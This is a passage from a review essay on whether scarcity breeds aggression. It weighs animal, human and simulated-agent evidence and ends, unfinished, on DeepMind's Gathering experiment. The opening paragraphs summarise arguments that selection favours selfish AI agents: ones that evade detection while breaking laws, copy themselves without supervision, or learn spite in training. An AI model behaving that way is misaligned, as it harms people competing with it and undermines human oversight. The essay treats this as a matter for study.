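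*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks, makes a broader evolutionary argument. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions as companies copy and modify whatever works, and that selfish agents will tend to outcompete others. "Selfish" here means behaving in ways that spread one's own design at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends to. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better.

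Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many meek and obedient animals. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for, and so far people decide which AI systems to build and release. They grant that domestication does not guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and that AI systems could be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

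The comparison with dogs is less reassuring when resources are scarce in training. A designer who rewards agents for collecting apples in a field that has few selects for whatever behavior gets apples. If attacking other agents helps, the designer unintentionally selects for aggression.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders relied on outward behaviour for millennia, though he accepts that this carries some risk.

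Boudry also objects that agents in training are not struggling to survive. He quotes Eric Drexler, who writes about AI and evolution, to argue that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". When an agent loses a fight in training, its parameters change slightly and it plays again. This is a good reason to doubt that training will produce the drives of an evolved animal, such as an instinct for self-preservation. But even without such drives, a policy can keep attacking when food is abundant if it has learned a rule that ignores food or if its rivals still attack.

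Some training methods do come closer to a competition for survival. Hammond and colleagues mention methods modelled on evolution, and expect that these could become more important. If a developer copies the agents that score above their rivals' average and discards the rest, the condition for spite applies even when each agent's score counts only its own apples. An agent would then rarely gain enough from harming one rival among hundreds to make up for the loss to its own score, but it could when only two or three agents compete for each place.

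## Animal studies that varied food or observed shortage

Ecologists have tested the threshold models by giving groups of animals different amounts of food and counting the attacks. *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids* (Grant, Girard and colleagues, 2002) reports two such experiments with young fish that competed for short-lived patches of food. The richest treatment had 24 times as much food as the poorest in one experiment and 64 times as much in the other. In both, aggression followed the dome, peaking at intermediate food levels.

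Attacks peaked at intermediate food levels partly because the fish met more often. The share of meetings that ended in an attack was also higher, and only that share measures how ready a fish is to attack. If meetings double and one in ten still ends in an attack, attacks double even though no fish treats a rival any differently. The number of tags in an apple game could likewise rise because agents meet more often or because they tag more readily when they meet.

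### Both sides of the dome

In *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*, Toobaie and Grant (2013) measured the dome-shaped relationship between food and aggression in more detail. They ran 30 trials, each with 12 young rainbow trout in an artificial stream less than two metres long. A feeder at the upstream end delivered one of six daily rations, from 0.62 to 20 per cent of the fish's body weight. After a week, they watched each fish for 15 minutes.

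Groups of fish performed about 130 aggressive acts each at the 5 per cent ration, compared with about 45 at the smallest ration and the two largest. At intermediate rations, 60 to 70 per cent of the fish were aggressive, compared with about 40 per cent at the other rations, and each aggressive fish was also more aggressive.

If the experiment had used only two rations, its conclusion would have depended on which two. Comparing 0.62 with 20 per cent would have suggested that food makes no difference to aggression. Comparing 0.62 with 5 per cent would have suggested that scarcity makes trout peaceful, and comparing 5 with 20 per cent that it makes them aggressive. Toobaie and Grant knew of only two earlier studies that had found the whole dome-shaped pattern, and both had used a wide range of food levels. The result of an experiment that trains agents in one "scarce" and one "abundant" setting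 could likewise depend on the levels chosen.

Wild trout may experience only the food levels on the rising side of the dome-shaped curve, because they rarely find more food than the 5 per cent ration. At 10 and 20 per cent, the experimental fish left some food uneaten. Toobaie and Grant therefore expect that in natural streams more food usually leads to more defence.

The results at the high-food end of the dome fit the theory well. In each stream, one fish took over the stretch just below the feeder. It grew faster than the others at the four smaller rations but not at 10 or 20 per cent, where the best place no longer brought extra growth. The results at the low-food end fit less well. On the smallest ration, the dominant fish in two of the five groups attacked nobody while the researchers watched, but trout as a whole defended territories less rather than stopping completely, as the original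 threshold model predicts they would. Toobaie and Grant also could not rule out that the trout attacked more at 5 per cent because more intruders came.

Scarcity is harder to create in the wild. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, spread 45 sugar-water feeders over 44 hectares of Quebec countryside. They tracked 88 males over three summers using a tag on each bird and a detector on each feeder. In the third summer, they raised the sugar concentration from 20 to 35 per cent at 15 feeders, which they reselected each week.

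The detectors recorded visits but not attacks, so the researchers had to infer defence. If rivals visit a feeder less often when a male concentrates his own visits there, he is probably keeping them away. On average, rivals visited a feeder 53 per cent less when a male made all of his visits there than when he made none. This effect was no stronger at sweeter feeders and no weaker where there were more rivals. Rivals visited more when the feeder was sweeter or there were more of them, so the male had less of it to himself even though he seemed to defend it just as well.

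None of the hummingbirds faced scarcity, so this result is not good evidence that they ignore it. Each feeder held nearly half a litre, and the researchers replaced it every week. Rousseu and colleagues acknowledge that this abundance may have weakened the incentive to defend feeders. Both sugar levels therefore probably belong on the right-hand side of the dome. The males also ranged from no apparent defence to very strong defence, and they may guard feeders partly to attract females.

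### Hunger and the size of the prize

Food can make male fruit flies attack each other more even when it doesn't increase the time they spend close together. Lim, Eyjólfsdóttir and colleagues (2014), in *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila*, put pairs of males in a small arena and counted lunges. A patch of food in the middle draws both flies to the same spot, which could by itself cause more fights, so the researchers covered the whole floor with food. The flies then spent no more time close together than on a floor without food, but they still lunged more.

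The researchers also varied the size of the patch. Lunges became more frequent as the patch grew to 707 square millimetres, then declined. At 2,376 square millimetres, the largest size, they were significantly less frequent than at the peak. To test whether this was because a big patch is harder to guard, the researchers diluted the food in the largest patch to 30 per cent, so that it held about as much nutrition as the 707-square-millimetre patch. The flies fought about as much as they did on the smaller patch, so the amount of food had reduced the fighting, not the area to be defended.

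In that experiment, scarcity in the sense of less food on offer made flies fight less, but hunger can make them fight more. In *‘Hangry’ Drosophila*, Edmunds, Wigby and Perry (2021) kept males without food for up to six days, then tested them in 265 pairs, giving each pair a food patch of the same size, two millimetres across. Males that had gone 48 hours or longer without food were more aggressive than fed ones, even though they had lost weight. They lunged and fenced (sparred with their legs) more, but did not chase each other more.

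The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues changed the size of the prize, as in the threshold model, while Edmunds and colleagues changed how much the flies needed it, as in the hawk-dove example with hunger. The table multiplies the size of the prize by the need for it, using invented numbers.

| | Bites in the patch | Worth of each bite | Worth of the patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
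| Fed fly, ordinary patch | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Hungry fly, ordinary patch | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Fed fly, poor patch | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hungry fly, poor patch | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A real famine usually moves an animal from the first row to the last. In this example, the patch's value falls from 10 to 6. If hunger made each bite worth six times as much instead of three, the value would rise to 12, and the fly would have more reason to fight than before the famine.

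The trout on the smallest ration had spent a week with little food and were competing for very little. They fought less than the trout on the 5 per cent ration. Either the food was too little to be worth fighting over, despite their hunger, or they were saving energy. The experiment doesn't show which.

Even with 265 pairs of flies tested, the effect of hunger on fighting is somewhat uncertain. Hungry males spent more time on the food patch, and pairs that spent more time there fought more (a correlation of 0.38), so some of the extra fighting probably came from crowding. Edmunds and colleagues also point out that females come to food patches to lay eggs. A hungry male with little time left to live may therefore be fighting for a last chance to mate as well as for food.

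A shorter fast did not make flies more aggressive in Wang and Sokolowski (2017), *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene*. After 24 hours without food, males from three laboratory strains fenced less and made fewer wing threats, and they were no more likely to box or tussle. There were only about 11 pairs for each combination of strain and treatment. Edmunds and colleagues also found no significant rise in aggression at 24 hours, so one day does not seem long enough to make flies more aggressive. It is unclear why fencing and wing threats became rarer in Wang and Sokolowski's study.

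### Adding competitors

The fish and fly experiments varied food or hunger and kept the number of rivals fixed. Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst (2016), in *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density*, varied both food and the number of competitors. They grew *Colpidium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, in tubes of water. They combined two levels of food for the bacteria, one four times the other, with a range of starting densities up to about 263 cells per millilitre. After 72 hours they measured how much each population had grown. Contamination spoiled 23 of the 100 tubes.

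To estimate the kind of competition, they used a standard formula for how much each consumer eats:

$$f = \frac{a R C^{m}}{1 + a h R C^{m}}$$

Here $R$ is the amount of food, $C$ is the density of consumers, $a$ is the rate at which a consumer finds food and $h$ is the time it needs to handle each item. The exponent $m$ measures interference. If $m = 0$, then $C^m = 1$ and consumers affect each other only by eating the food, which is scramble competition. If $m = -1$, $R C^m$ is the amount of food per consumer, so doubling the consumers slows each one's feeding as much as halving the food would, even before any food has been eaten.

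As density increased, the estimate of $m$ fell from −0.24 to −1.03 on average. Doubling the density has the same immediate effect on each cell as removing 15 per cent of the food at the first value ($2^{-0.24} \approx 0.85$) and about half at the second. The amount of food had no significant effect on $m$. Extra food increased growth much less in the crowded tubes than in the sparse ones.

Cutting the food and adding competitors both leave less food per individual, but only adding competitors shifted these populations from scramble competition towards interference. The result is weak evidence about aggression, however. Holdridge and colleagues inferred the interference from growth rates and did not observe it directly. They think the cells mostly bumped into each other and formed mats that blocked access to the bacteria, neither of which requires an attack.

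### When a habitat loses its resource

Shortages in nature can last for years, far longer than the days or weeks of a laboratory experiment. In 2016 a marine heatwave killed much of the coral on many reefs. Butterflyfish eat coral and defend patches of it, so they lost much of their food. Researchers had recorded how these fish behaved towards each other before the heatwave, and they returned to 10 of the reefs afterwards. *Synchronous behavioural shifts in reef fishes linked to mass coral bleaching* (2018) reports that aggression had fallen by two-thirds.

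Cosmos' *Coral bleaching starves fish* reports the researchers' explanation that territories may have broken down as the fish roamed further to find enough to eat. That would put the territories below the lower threshold for defence. *Rapid resource depletion on coral reefs disrupts competitor recognition processes*, a later analysis of 3,770 encounters, reports that coral cover fell by 18 to 65 per cent and the fish changed their diets. Many butterflyfish live in stable mated pairs, so their fights are mostly about food, and a change in mating is unlikely to explain the drop in fighting. But the fish were also malnourished, and a weak fish may fight less whether or not its territory is still worth defending.

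Bleaching may have had a different effect on anemonefish, which live in groups among the tentacles of an anemone. *Anemonefish prioritize mutualistic partner over social group during a marine heatwave* compares 11 bleached anemones with 12 unbleached ones. Between the height of the heatwave and its end, aggression roughly tripled in the bleached anemones but did not change significantly in the unbleached ones. The difference between the two groups at the end was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the evidence is suggestive at best. If bleaching does affect the two kinds of fish differently, the reason may be that butterflyfish can look for coral elsewhere, while anemonefish have few other places to live.

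On 20 September 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed 63 per cent of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico whose rhesus macaques could not leave. The trees had not recovered five years later. Temperatures in the open regularly passed 40 °C, and shade, which was about 7 °C cooler, became scarce. Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, expected more fighting, partly because rhesus macaques are reputed to be among the most despotic primates. The researchers had observations of 790 adults in seven social groups from 2013 to 2022.

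The monkeys became more tolerant of one another after the hurricane. In the first year, their tendency to be within two metres of another monkey more than tripled. It then declined, but two to five years after the storm it was still clearly higher than before. Aggression fell below its pre-hurricane level and stayed there up to 2022, even though the monkeys spent more time close together. The population stayed about the same size, so each monkey had about as many competitors as before.

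Tolerance was also linked to survival after the hurricane. A monkey with about 13 more companions than average had a 43 per cent lower risk of death, whereas the number of companions had not predicted survival before the storm. How often a monkey attacked or was attacked made no detectable difference to its survival in either period.

One plausible reason for the peace is that monkeys don't use up shade as they do food, so a newcomer takes nothing from the others until the space is full. Driving the newcomer away would also mean running about in dangerous heat. In Brown's terms, defending shade brought little benefit and had become riskier. Food was never short in the same way, because the colony's staff got food and water to the island within three days of the storm and kept feeding the animals daily. The macaques' behaviour is therefore not evidence that hunger makes primates peaceful.

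The aggression data also have weaknesses. Observers had to record aggression by a different method after the hurricane, so Testard and colleagues left 2018 out of that comparison. A few months before the storm, staff had begun to spread the food more widely across the island, and the researchers accept that this may explain part of the drop in aggression. The feeding change would not easily explain the rise in tolerance, which was greatest in the afternoon, hours after the morning feed.

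Other animals have also become more sociable after disasters. *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change*, a review of animal behaviour in disturbed habitats, describes similar increases in spotted dolphins and fairy-wrens, where displaced animals met more often. It describes those increases as short-term, but the macaques' tolerance lasted for years.

### Would the change outlast the shortage?

The macaques stayed more tolerant for at least five years, but shade was scarce for just as long. Their tolerance could therefore be a lasting trait or a daily adjustment to present conditions.

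Testard and colleagues looked for evidence that the monkeys were doing more than crowding together under the remaining trees. In the cooler morning hours, when monkeys need less shade, they were near each other almost twice as often as before the hurricane. In the summer of 2019, 41 per cent of close encounters took place in the open. The researchers conclude that the monkeys had changed how they dealt with each other in general.

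That is closer to a disposition, but it is still not a test of one. Monkeys that spent more time near others in the morning also spent more time near others in the afternoon, so a monkey may tolerate a neighbour in the morning to secure a place beside it later. If so, the morning tolerance still depends on the afternoon shortage.

It is also unclear how much of the change happened within individuals. Only 258 of the 790 monkeys were observed both before and after the storm. Among those that had been less tolerant than average, the ones that changed most tended to survive longest, so some individuals did adjust. But if tolerant monkeys lived longer, deaths among the others would also have made the population more tolerant. In an interview with the US broadcaster NPR (Daniel, 2024), the researcher Jorg Massen asked what hormonal, genetic or epigenetic mechanism caused the change, and warned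 against overestimating how flexible the animals are.

The trout experiment cannot show whether earlier scarcity produces a lasting trait, because all the fish came from one hatchery and ate the same feed until the researchers divided them among the rations. It compares conditions along a single row of the crossover test.

Edmunds and colleagues came closer to the comparison down a column. Their flies had different histories but met in the same vial with the same patch of food, so the extra aggression of the starved flies is by definition a carry-over. But the starved flies were still hungry when they were tested, and that hunger may have made them more aggressive. If flies that had starved and then regained their weight still fought more than flies that had never starved, hunger could not explain the difference. A lasting effect might even reduce aggression, since poor food during development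 makes male flies less aggressive as adults, according to *A resource-poor developmental diet reduces adult aggression in male Drosophila melanogaster*.

Wild mouse lemurs allow a comparison over a much longer history of scarcity. In *Sources of variation in social tolerance in mouse lemurs (Microcebus spp.)*, Evasoa, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) caught animals of six species in Madagascar, four from dry forests and two from humid forests, where food should be more plentiful. They put each of 71 pairs of unfamiliar animals in a cage with a single bowl of banana. If a history of scarcity made animals hostile, the dry-forest lemurs should have been less tolerant and more aggressive.

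Male pairs from the humid forests shared space more and touched each other more, as the researchers had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, these pairs also attacked each other more and had more conflicts. Male-female pairs showed no consistent difference between the forest types.

We can conclude very little about scarcity from this study. The researchers inferred each forest's food supply from rainfall rather than measuring it. The two humid-forest species are close relatives, and females of both were breeding at the time, so habitat is only one of several differences between them and the other lemurs. Even a clear result could be due to either each lemur's own experience or its species' evolved behavior. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to raise some animals with plenty of food and others of the same stock with little, then feed them all alike before testing.

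## Studies of animals and people after long exposure to scarcity

Researchers have run roughly this experiment on fruit flies. In *A resource-poor developmental diet reduces adult aggression in male Drosophila melanogaster*, Edmunds, Wigby and Perry, who also ran the starvation experiment, raised larvae on food with a little yeast, the flies' main source of protein, or with two or twelve times that amount. As adults, all the males ate the same food until the researchers put them in pairs beside a small food patch. No male had gone without food for longer than any other, so current hunger is a much less likely explanation for any difference in aggression than it was for the starved flies.

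Males fed either of the two poorer diets early in life were less likely to lunge, the flies' main form of attack, than males fed the richest. Early diet therefore had a lasting effect, but in the opposite direction to the one people worry about in AI agents. The effect was also narrow, since early diet made no detectable difference either to the number of lunges among males that lunged or to the total time that males spent on aggression.

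Edmunds and her co-workers had considered two opposite predictions. A poor start might leave an animal less able to fight, or it might make the animal value food more and fight harder for it. Their result fits the first prediction better. The poorly fed males weighed 12 per cent less than the best-fed, but this difference did not explain the result. The team suspects other physical effects, such as smaller energy reserves.

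A simulated agent that gathered few apples in training does not end up smaller or short of energy unless its designer built in that effect. So even if going hungry when young usually made animals more peaceful, we could not expect the same of agents.

### Past rations and present rations

Studies of fish reared on low rations can differ in whether the shortage had ended when the researchers measured aggression. It was still going on in Wyman and Hotaling (1988), *A test of the model of the economic defendability of a resource*. They raised two species of cichlid to maturity on low, medium or high rations and recorded how often the fish charged, rammed and held territories.

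Fish on low rations were highly territorial while they were small, but gave up their territories as they grew and a low ration had to feed a greater mass of fish. Fish on high rations started out peaceful and became more territorial as they grew. Those on medium rations defended territories throughout. The food available per gram of fish explains this pattern, because it had the dome-shaped relation to territorial behaviour that the threshold models predict. Age alone cannot explain it, because the low-ration and high-ration fish changed in opposite directions as they got older. The low-ration fish stopped defending territories despite plenty of early practice, which is good evidence of conditional aggression. But Wyman and Hotaling did not move the fish to a common ration, so their study doesn't measure carry-over.

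In another cichlid study, *Competition level determines compensatory growth abilities*, Segers and Taborsky (2012) hand-raised young fish from 11 clutches. For two weeks, each fish lived alone in a net cage and got either 2.5 or 7.5 milligrams of flakes a day. They then put two low-ration and two high-ration siblings together in each tank. Some tanks got three times as much food as others, so present scarcity varied as well as past scarcity.

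The previously underfed fish were much less aggressive than the previously well-fed fish at both food levels. Present scarcity made the well-fed group more aggressive and the underfed group less so. Averaging across all the fish could have hidden both changes.

Size may account for all of this. After two weeks the high-ration fish averaged 15.3 millimetres long and the low-ration fish 13.8, and a small fish has good reason not to attack a bigger one. The small fish caught up in 7 of the 11 tanks with more food, but the researchers could not test whether the difference in aggression lasted after that. They told the groups apart by size, so they had to stop recording when the sizes matched.

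Han and Dingemanse (2017), in *You are what you eat*, came closest to a full crossover test. They raised field crickets on food rich in either protein or carbohydrate, then randomly assigned each new adult to one of the two diets for four weeks before testing it. Males that had eaten the high-protein food as juveniles were heavier and more aggressive as adults. But all the crickets could eat as much as they liked, so the effect came from what the food contained, not how much there was.

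Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Transient behavioral effects of feed restriction in a white feathered laying hen* reports no overall effect of restricted feeding on aggression in young hens. Aggression rose more slowly with age in the restricted birds, but they caught up by 22 weeks. By contrast, African striped mice that lack protein early in life become more aggressive, according to the literature that Edmunds and her co-workers reviewed, and *Neurological and Epigenetic Implications of Nutritional Deficiencies on Psychopathology* describes the same result in rats fed a low-protein diet soon after birth. These are again shortages of a nutrient, and a lack of protein may change how a growing brain develops, which is different from an animal learning that food is worth fighting for.

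### Ten years on different diets

The longest exposure in any of these experiments lasted about ten years, which is hundreds of generations for a fruit fly. *Long-Term Dietary Restriction Leads to Development of Alternative Fighting Strategies* (Legros, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared two lines of flies from the same original stock. One had lived on food with sugar and the other on food without it. The researchers put pairs of males from the same line beside a cup of food and watched for lunges.

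Males from the sugar line fought in every trial, while those from the sugar-free line fought in 65 per cent of trials. The sugar-free males also lunged less and made more wing threats, in which a fly raises its wings without touching its rival. A threat came before any lunge in 7 of the sugar-free line's 13 fights and in 3 of the sugar line's 22.

Legros and colleagues then raised each line on the other's diet for three months, and the differences remained. The new diet affected only one of their measures of aggression, the number of lunges per aggressive meeting. Three months is several generations, so the males in this test had never lived on their line's old food. They had inherited whatever made the lines different, rather than picking it up from their own experience.

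Although the study's title credits diet, the result is weaker evidence for a lasting effect of diet than it looks, because there was only one line on each diet. The sugar line came from a laboratory at Harvard and the sugar-free line from one in Toulouse, and the two had been apart since at least 2010. In a small captive population, genes can become common or rare by chance, which biologists call drift. Two lines kept apart for that long could differ in aggression even if they had eaten identical food. More fights would not fix this, because each line counts as only one observation of the effect of diet, just as each trained population of agents would.

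The sugar-free food also had two and a half times as much yeast, so the flies may have adapted to extra protein. This diet is hard to call scarce, since it had less of one nutrient but more of another. The sugar-free flies were also less active and slept more in the mornings, when the tests took place. Legros and colleagues reply that sluggishness might delay the first lunge but would not produce more threats. That seems right, but sluggishness could still partly explain why these flies fought less.

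A better design would split one stock into several populations per diet. Fly researchers have also used long exposure to poor food to study competition other than fighting. In *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*, Vijendravarma, Narasimha and Kawecki kept populations at low density on extremely poor larval food for 84 generations. The larvae evolved to do better in scramble competition for a limited amount of rich food.

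Several populations of flies kept short of food as larvae for 118 generations also evolved a greater tendency to eat other larvae. Because this happened in more than one population, drift is a less likely explanation than it is for the two lines in the sugar experiment. Unlike an agent that tags a rival, though, a cannibal larva gets food directly from its victim.

### Learning from hunger or learning from fights

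If scarcity leads to fights, an animal that grows up in scarcity goes hungry and fights more than usual, and either experience could affect its later behaviour. Adult male crickets become far more aggressive after they win a fight and submissive after they lose one, whether or not they are hungry.

Balsam and Stevenson (2020), in *Pre-adult aggression and its long-term behavioural consequences in crickets*, tested whether fights in youth have lasting effects of this kind. They staged contests between young males and then matched winners against winners and losers against losers. Unlike adults, the young crickets fought just as much the second time, whether they had won or lost. Their fights were also short and mild.

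Balsam and Stevenson raised one colony of young crickets on its own and another with ten adult males, which often attacked them. They took young males from both colonies and kept each one alone for at least two weeks, until it was mature. The males raised with adults then explored less and fought less fiercely than the others. All the crickets had the same kind of food, so early hunger does not explain the difference. Like the sugar experiment, the study had only one colony of each kind, but the exposure lasted only weeks, which left little time for drift.

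The crickets learned submission, but fights can also teach aggression, as they do in adult winners. A group's average aggression is therefore a poor measure of carry-over. Suppose every animal starts with an aggression score of 4, and after a season of fights over food the winners score 6 and the losers 2. If half are winners, the average is still 4, the same as in a peaceful group, even though every animal has changed. An experimenter who compared the averages would miss the carry-over, but could detect it by comparing the spread of scores.

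An experimenter can separate the effects of hunger from those of fighting over food by keeping animals hungry without rivals. Segers and Taborsky did this by raising each cichlid in its own cage, so the fish could not learn from fights during the shortage. If hunger alone made cichlids hostile, these fish should have shown that hostility afterwards, unless their small size hid it.

Another fly experiment instead made flies compete for food in a crowd. In *Why so Aggressive?*, Kilgour (2020) describes how she and her colleagues kept flies in vials for four days, with either 30 or 300 flies to a vial. Each vial had the same amount of food, which was ample for 30. They tested the flies before and after this period, each time in a separate arena with an unfamiliar fly. The flies came from two strains, one much more aggressive than the other, mixed in different proportions.

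The summary of *Data from: Carry-over effects of resource competition and social environment on aggression* (2019) reports no consistent effect of past competition for food. Males that had lived only with their own strain became more aggressive in both crowded and uncrowded vials, so shortage cannot be the reason. In crowded vials with both strains, males became less aggressive if the strains were equally common and more aggressive if their own strain made up a quarter of the group. Females' aggression did not change.

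So the flies a male had been housed with mattered at least as much as the amount of food. The researchers did not record aggression during the four days in the vials, so we don't know how much the males fought there. A male in a crowded vial had less food and also met far more rivals. Still, this is one of the few experiments designed to measure the later effects of competition for food, and it did not find that shortage makes flies more aggressive in general.

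Early separation from the mother can make male rats more aggressive as adults, according to *Effects of Early-Life Stress on the Brain and Behaviors*. Reviewers usually class this separation as a social stress, but a pup away from its mother also cannot nurse, so hunger and social experience are not entirely separate.

For agents that learn by reinforcement, the fights probably matter more than the scarcity itself, because an agent that has never been near a rival cannot have learned what reward an attack brings, no matter how few apples it has found.

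### Herders in southern Namibia

The best-known evidence about people comes from *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013), which compared livestock herders in two areas of southern Namibia. The land produced on average 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season in one area and less than 100 in the other. Population density was about the same in both, so herders in the low-yield area had much less forage per person. The researchers recruited 60 people in each area, all of them Nama, an indigenous people with a long tradition of herding on shared land.

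The participants played the joy-of-destruction game, which works as follows:

1. The researchers pair two people, who never learn each other's identity, and give each 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a local day's wage.
2. Each decides in private whether to pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money.
3. Each then tells the researchers what they expect the other to have done.
4. The researchers pay out what is left. There is no second round.

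A player's own earnings are:

| | Partner does not destroy | Partner destroys |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Player does not destroy** | 10 | 5 |
| **Player destroys** | 9 | 4 |

Destroying the partner's money always costs the player a dollar. It does not protect the player, because both players decide at the same time and neither can retaliate later. Choosing to destroy is therefore a fairly clean measure of spite.

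In the low-yield area, 40 per cent of the herders destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23.3 per cent in the high-yield area. We can also use the published percentages to work out how many people in each group expected their partner to be destructive.

| | Low-yield area | High-yield area |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected destruction, and destroyed | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Did not expect it, and destroyed anyway | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |
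| Everyone | 24 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

About a quarter of people in each area expected the worst, so herders in the low-yield area were no more suspicious of their neighbours, but they were more destructive whatever they expected. These answers deserve some caution because people gave them after deciding and may have wanted to justify themselves.

The same people also played a public goods game in groups of three. Each had another 10 dollars and could put any part of it into a shared project. Every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each of the three members, so the contributor lost 50 cents while the group as a whole gained 50 cents. Average contributions hardly differed between the areas, at 4.73 dollars in the low-yield area and 4.45 dollars in the high-yield area.

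Of the 38 people who destroyed money, 37 contributed to the project, and on average they gave slightly more than the others. General hostility across tasks therefore does not explain why the low-yield herders were more destructive. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but worry about falling behind when nobody can.

The order of the games mattered more than the area did. People who played the destruction game first contributed 3.86 dollars to the project on average, while those who played it second contributed 5.30. An unpleasant game can evidently affect how people behave in a different one a few minutes later, a much shorter time than the years of exposure to scarcity that the study is about.

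### What the comparison can support

Herders were not randomly assigned to the two areas, so less cooperative people might have moved to the poorer land. Prediger and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. The difference in pasture comes mainly from the soil, local authorities control who may settle where, and nobody had moved into or out of any of the places in the study in the previous ten years. The difference in destruction also remained when the researchers accounted for herd size, a rough measure of wealth there.

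The difference had a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. The researchers had predicted that direction, so the choice is defensible, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The test also treats the 120 people as independent, although they played in groups of six from the same settlement or livestock post. The study compared only two areas, so any other difference between them could be responsible for the result.

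The study has a more basic problem as evidence of carry-over, because the researchers visited at the end of the dry season, when pasture is scarcest. The low-yield herders had lived with scarcity for years and were still living with it during the visit. Their spite could be a lasting trait or a response to worry at the time, just as the starved flies' aggression could have been due to the hunger they still felt.

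People who had grown up in the low-yield area and moved to the high-yield one could have helped to settle this. But hardly anyone had moved between the areas, which is also why the comparison between them is credible.

Later studies have not filled this gap. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments with the joy-of-destruction game. The closest it comes to describing a replication under scarcity is Saleh's (2020) work with Syrian refugees. Refugees in camp districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy another person's money, especially if that person came from a different district. This supports the Namibian result, but the refugees were also still living under scarcity in the camp.

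Small changes to the game can affect how many people destroy money about as much as the difference between the Namibian areas does. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer (2019) with 480 people elsewhere in rural Namibia. When players were anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter, 29.8 per cent destroyed money, compared with 15.8 per cent when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person. The gap is 14 percentage points, and the gap between the low-yield and high-yield areas was 17. The comparison between areas is still fair, because the procedure was the same in both, but the rates are a poor measure of how spiteful people are in daily life.

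The evidence that past fighting has a lasting effect on people is somewhat better than the evidence that past scarcity does. Chuah and colleagues (2019) ran the game with Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia, where a civil conflict had ended in 2005. Those who had experienced the conflict were more destructive, especially towards members of the other ethnic group, even though the conflict was already over. People who lived through more of the conflict may also differ from others in other ways, but the result, like the cricket experiments, suggests that violence rather than hunger has the lasting effect.

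None of these studies shows that scarcity alone leaves people or animals more hostile once there is plenty. The fish and insects that grew up on poor food were mostly less aggressive afterwards, some mammals were more aggressive, and the people were still short of pasture or facilities when they were studied. This is weak evidence in either direction, and it doesn't rule out that the fights a shortage causes make people or animals more hostile later.

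## Experiments that trained simulated agents under scarcity

Simulated agents avoid several problems that make the animal studies hard to interpret, because an experimenter can change how fast the food grows back without changing anything else. But most of the direct evidence on scarcity in training still comes from two experiments that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2017.

### The Gathering game

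The first experiment used Gathering, a game that Joel Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. After an agent takes an apple, a new one appears after a fixed delay, called the respawn time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting the rival twice tags it, which removes it from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a tag, so the only benefit of tagging is time to collect apples without competition.

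The researchers varied how quickly apples respawned and how long agents were removed from play. There were always two agents, so scarcity here means that apples respawned more slowly. The agents trained for 40 million steps, split into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers measured aggression by the beam-use rate, which is how often the agents fired relative to the time both were in play.

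The agents learned by deep Q-learning. Each one has a neural network that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ it could take after observing $s$. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to a new observation $s'$, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

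Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term with $\gamma$ lets a shot that earns no immediate reward become valuable. Suppose the current estimate for firing is 8 points, and the agent can expect 10 points once its rival is gone. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shot that removes the rival implies a value of $0 + 0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$ for firing. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate rises from 8 to 8.19. After enough corrections, the estimate for firing can exceed the estimate for walking towards the next apple.

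An agent has to fire its beam before it can learn what firing does. All actions were random at the start of training, and the random share then fell gradually to a tenth, so the agents first fired by chance.

Agents fired more where apples respawned slowly. They also fired more where a tag removed the victim for longer. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", a slightly confusing name because the removal mostly harms the victim. A longer removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, although the attacker also loses more if the rival shoots first. Agents attacked more when an attack achieved more, so the second result is not evidence that they ignore what they could lose by fighting.

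The differences between environments appeared quite early in training and mostly persisted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose. Each pair of agents stayed in the environment where it had trained, so this persistence is not carry-over from one environment to another.

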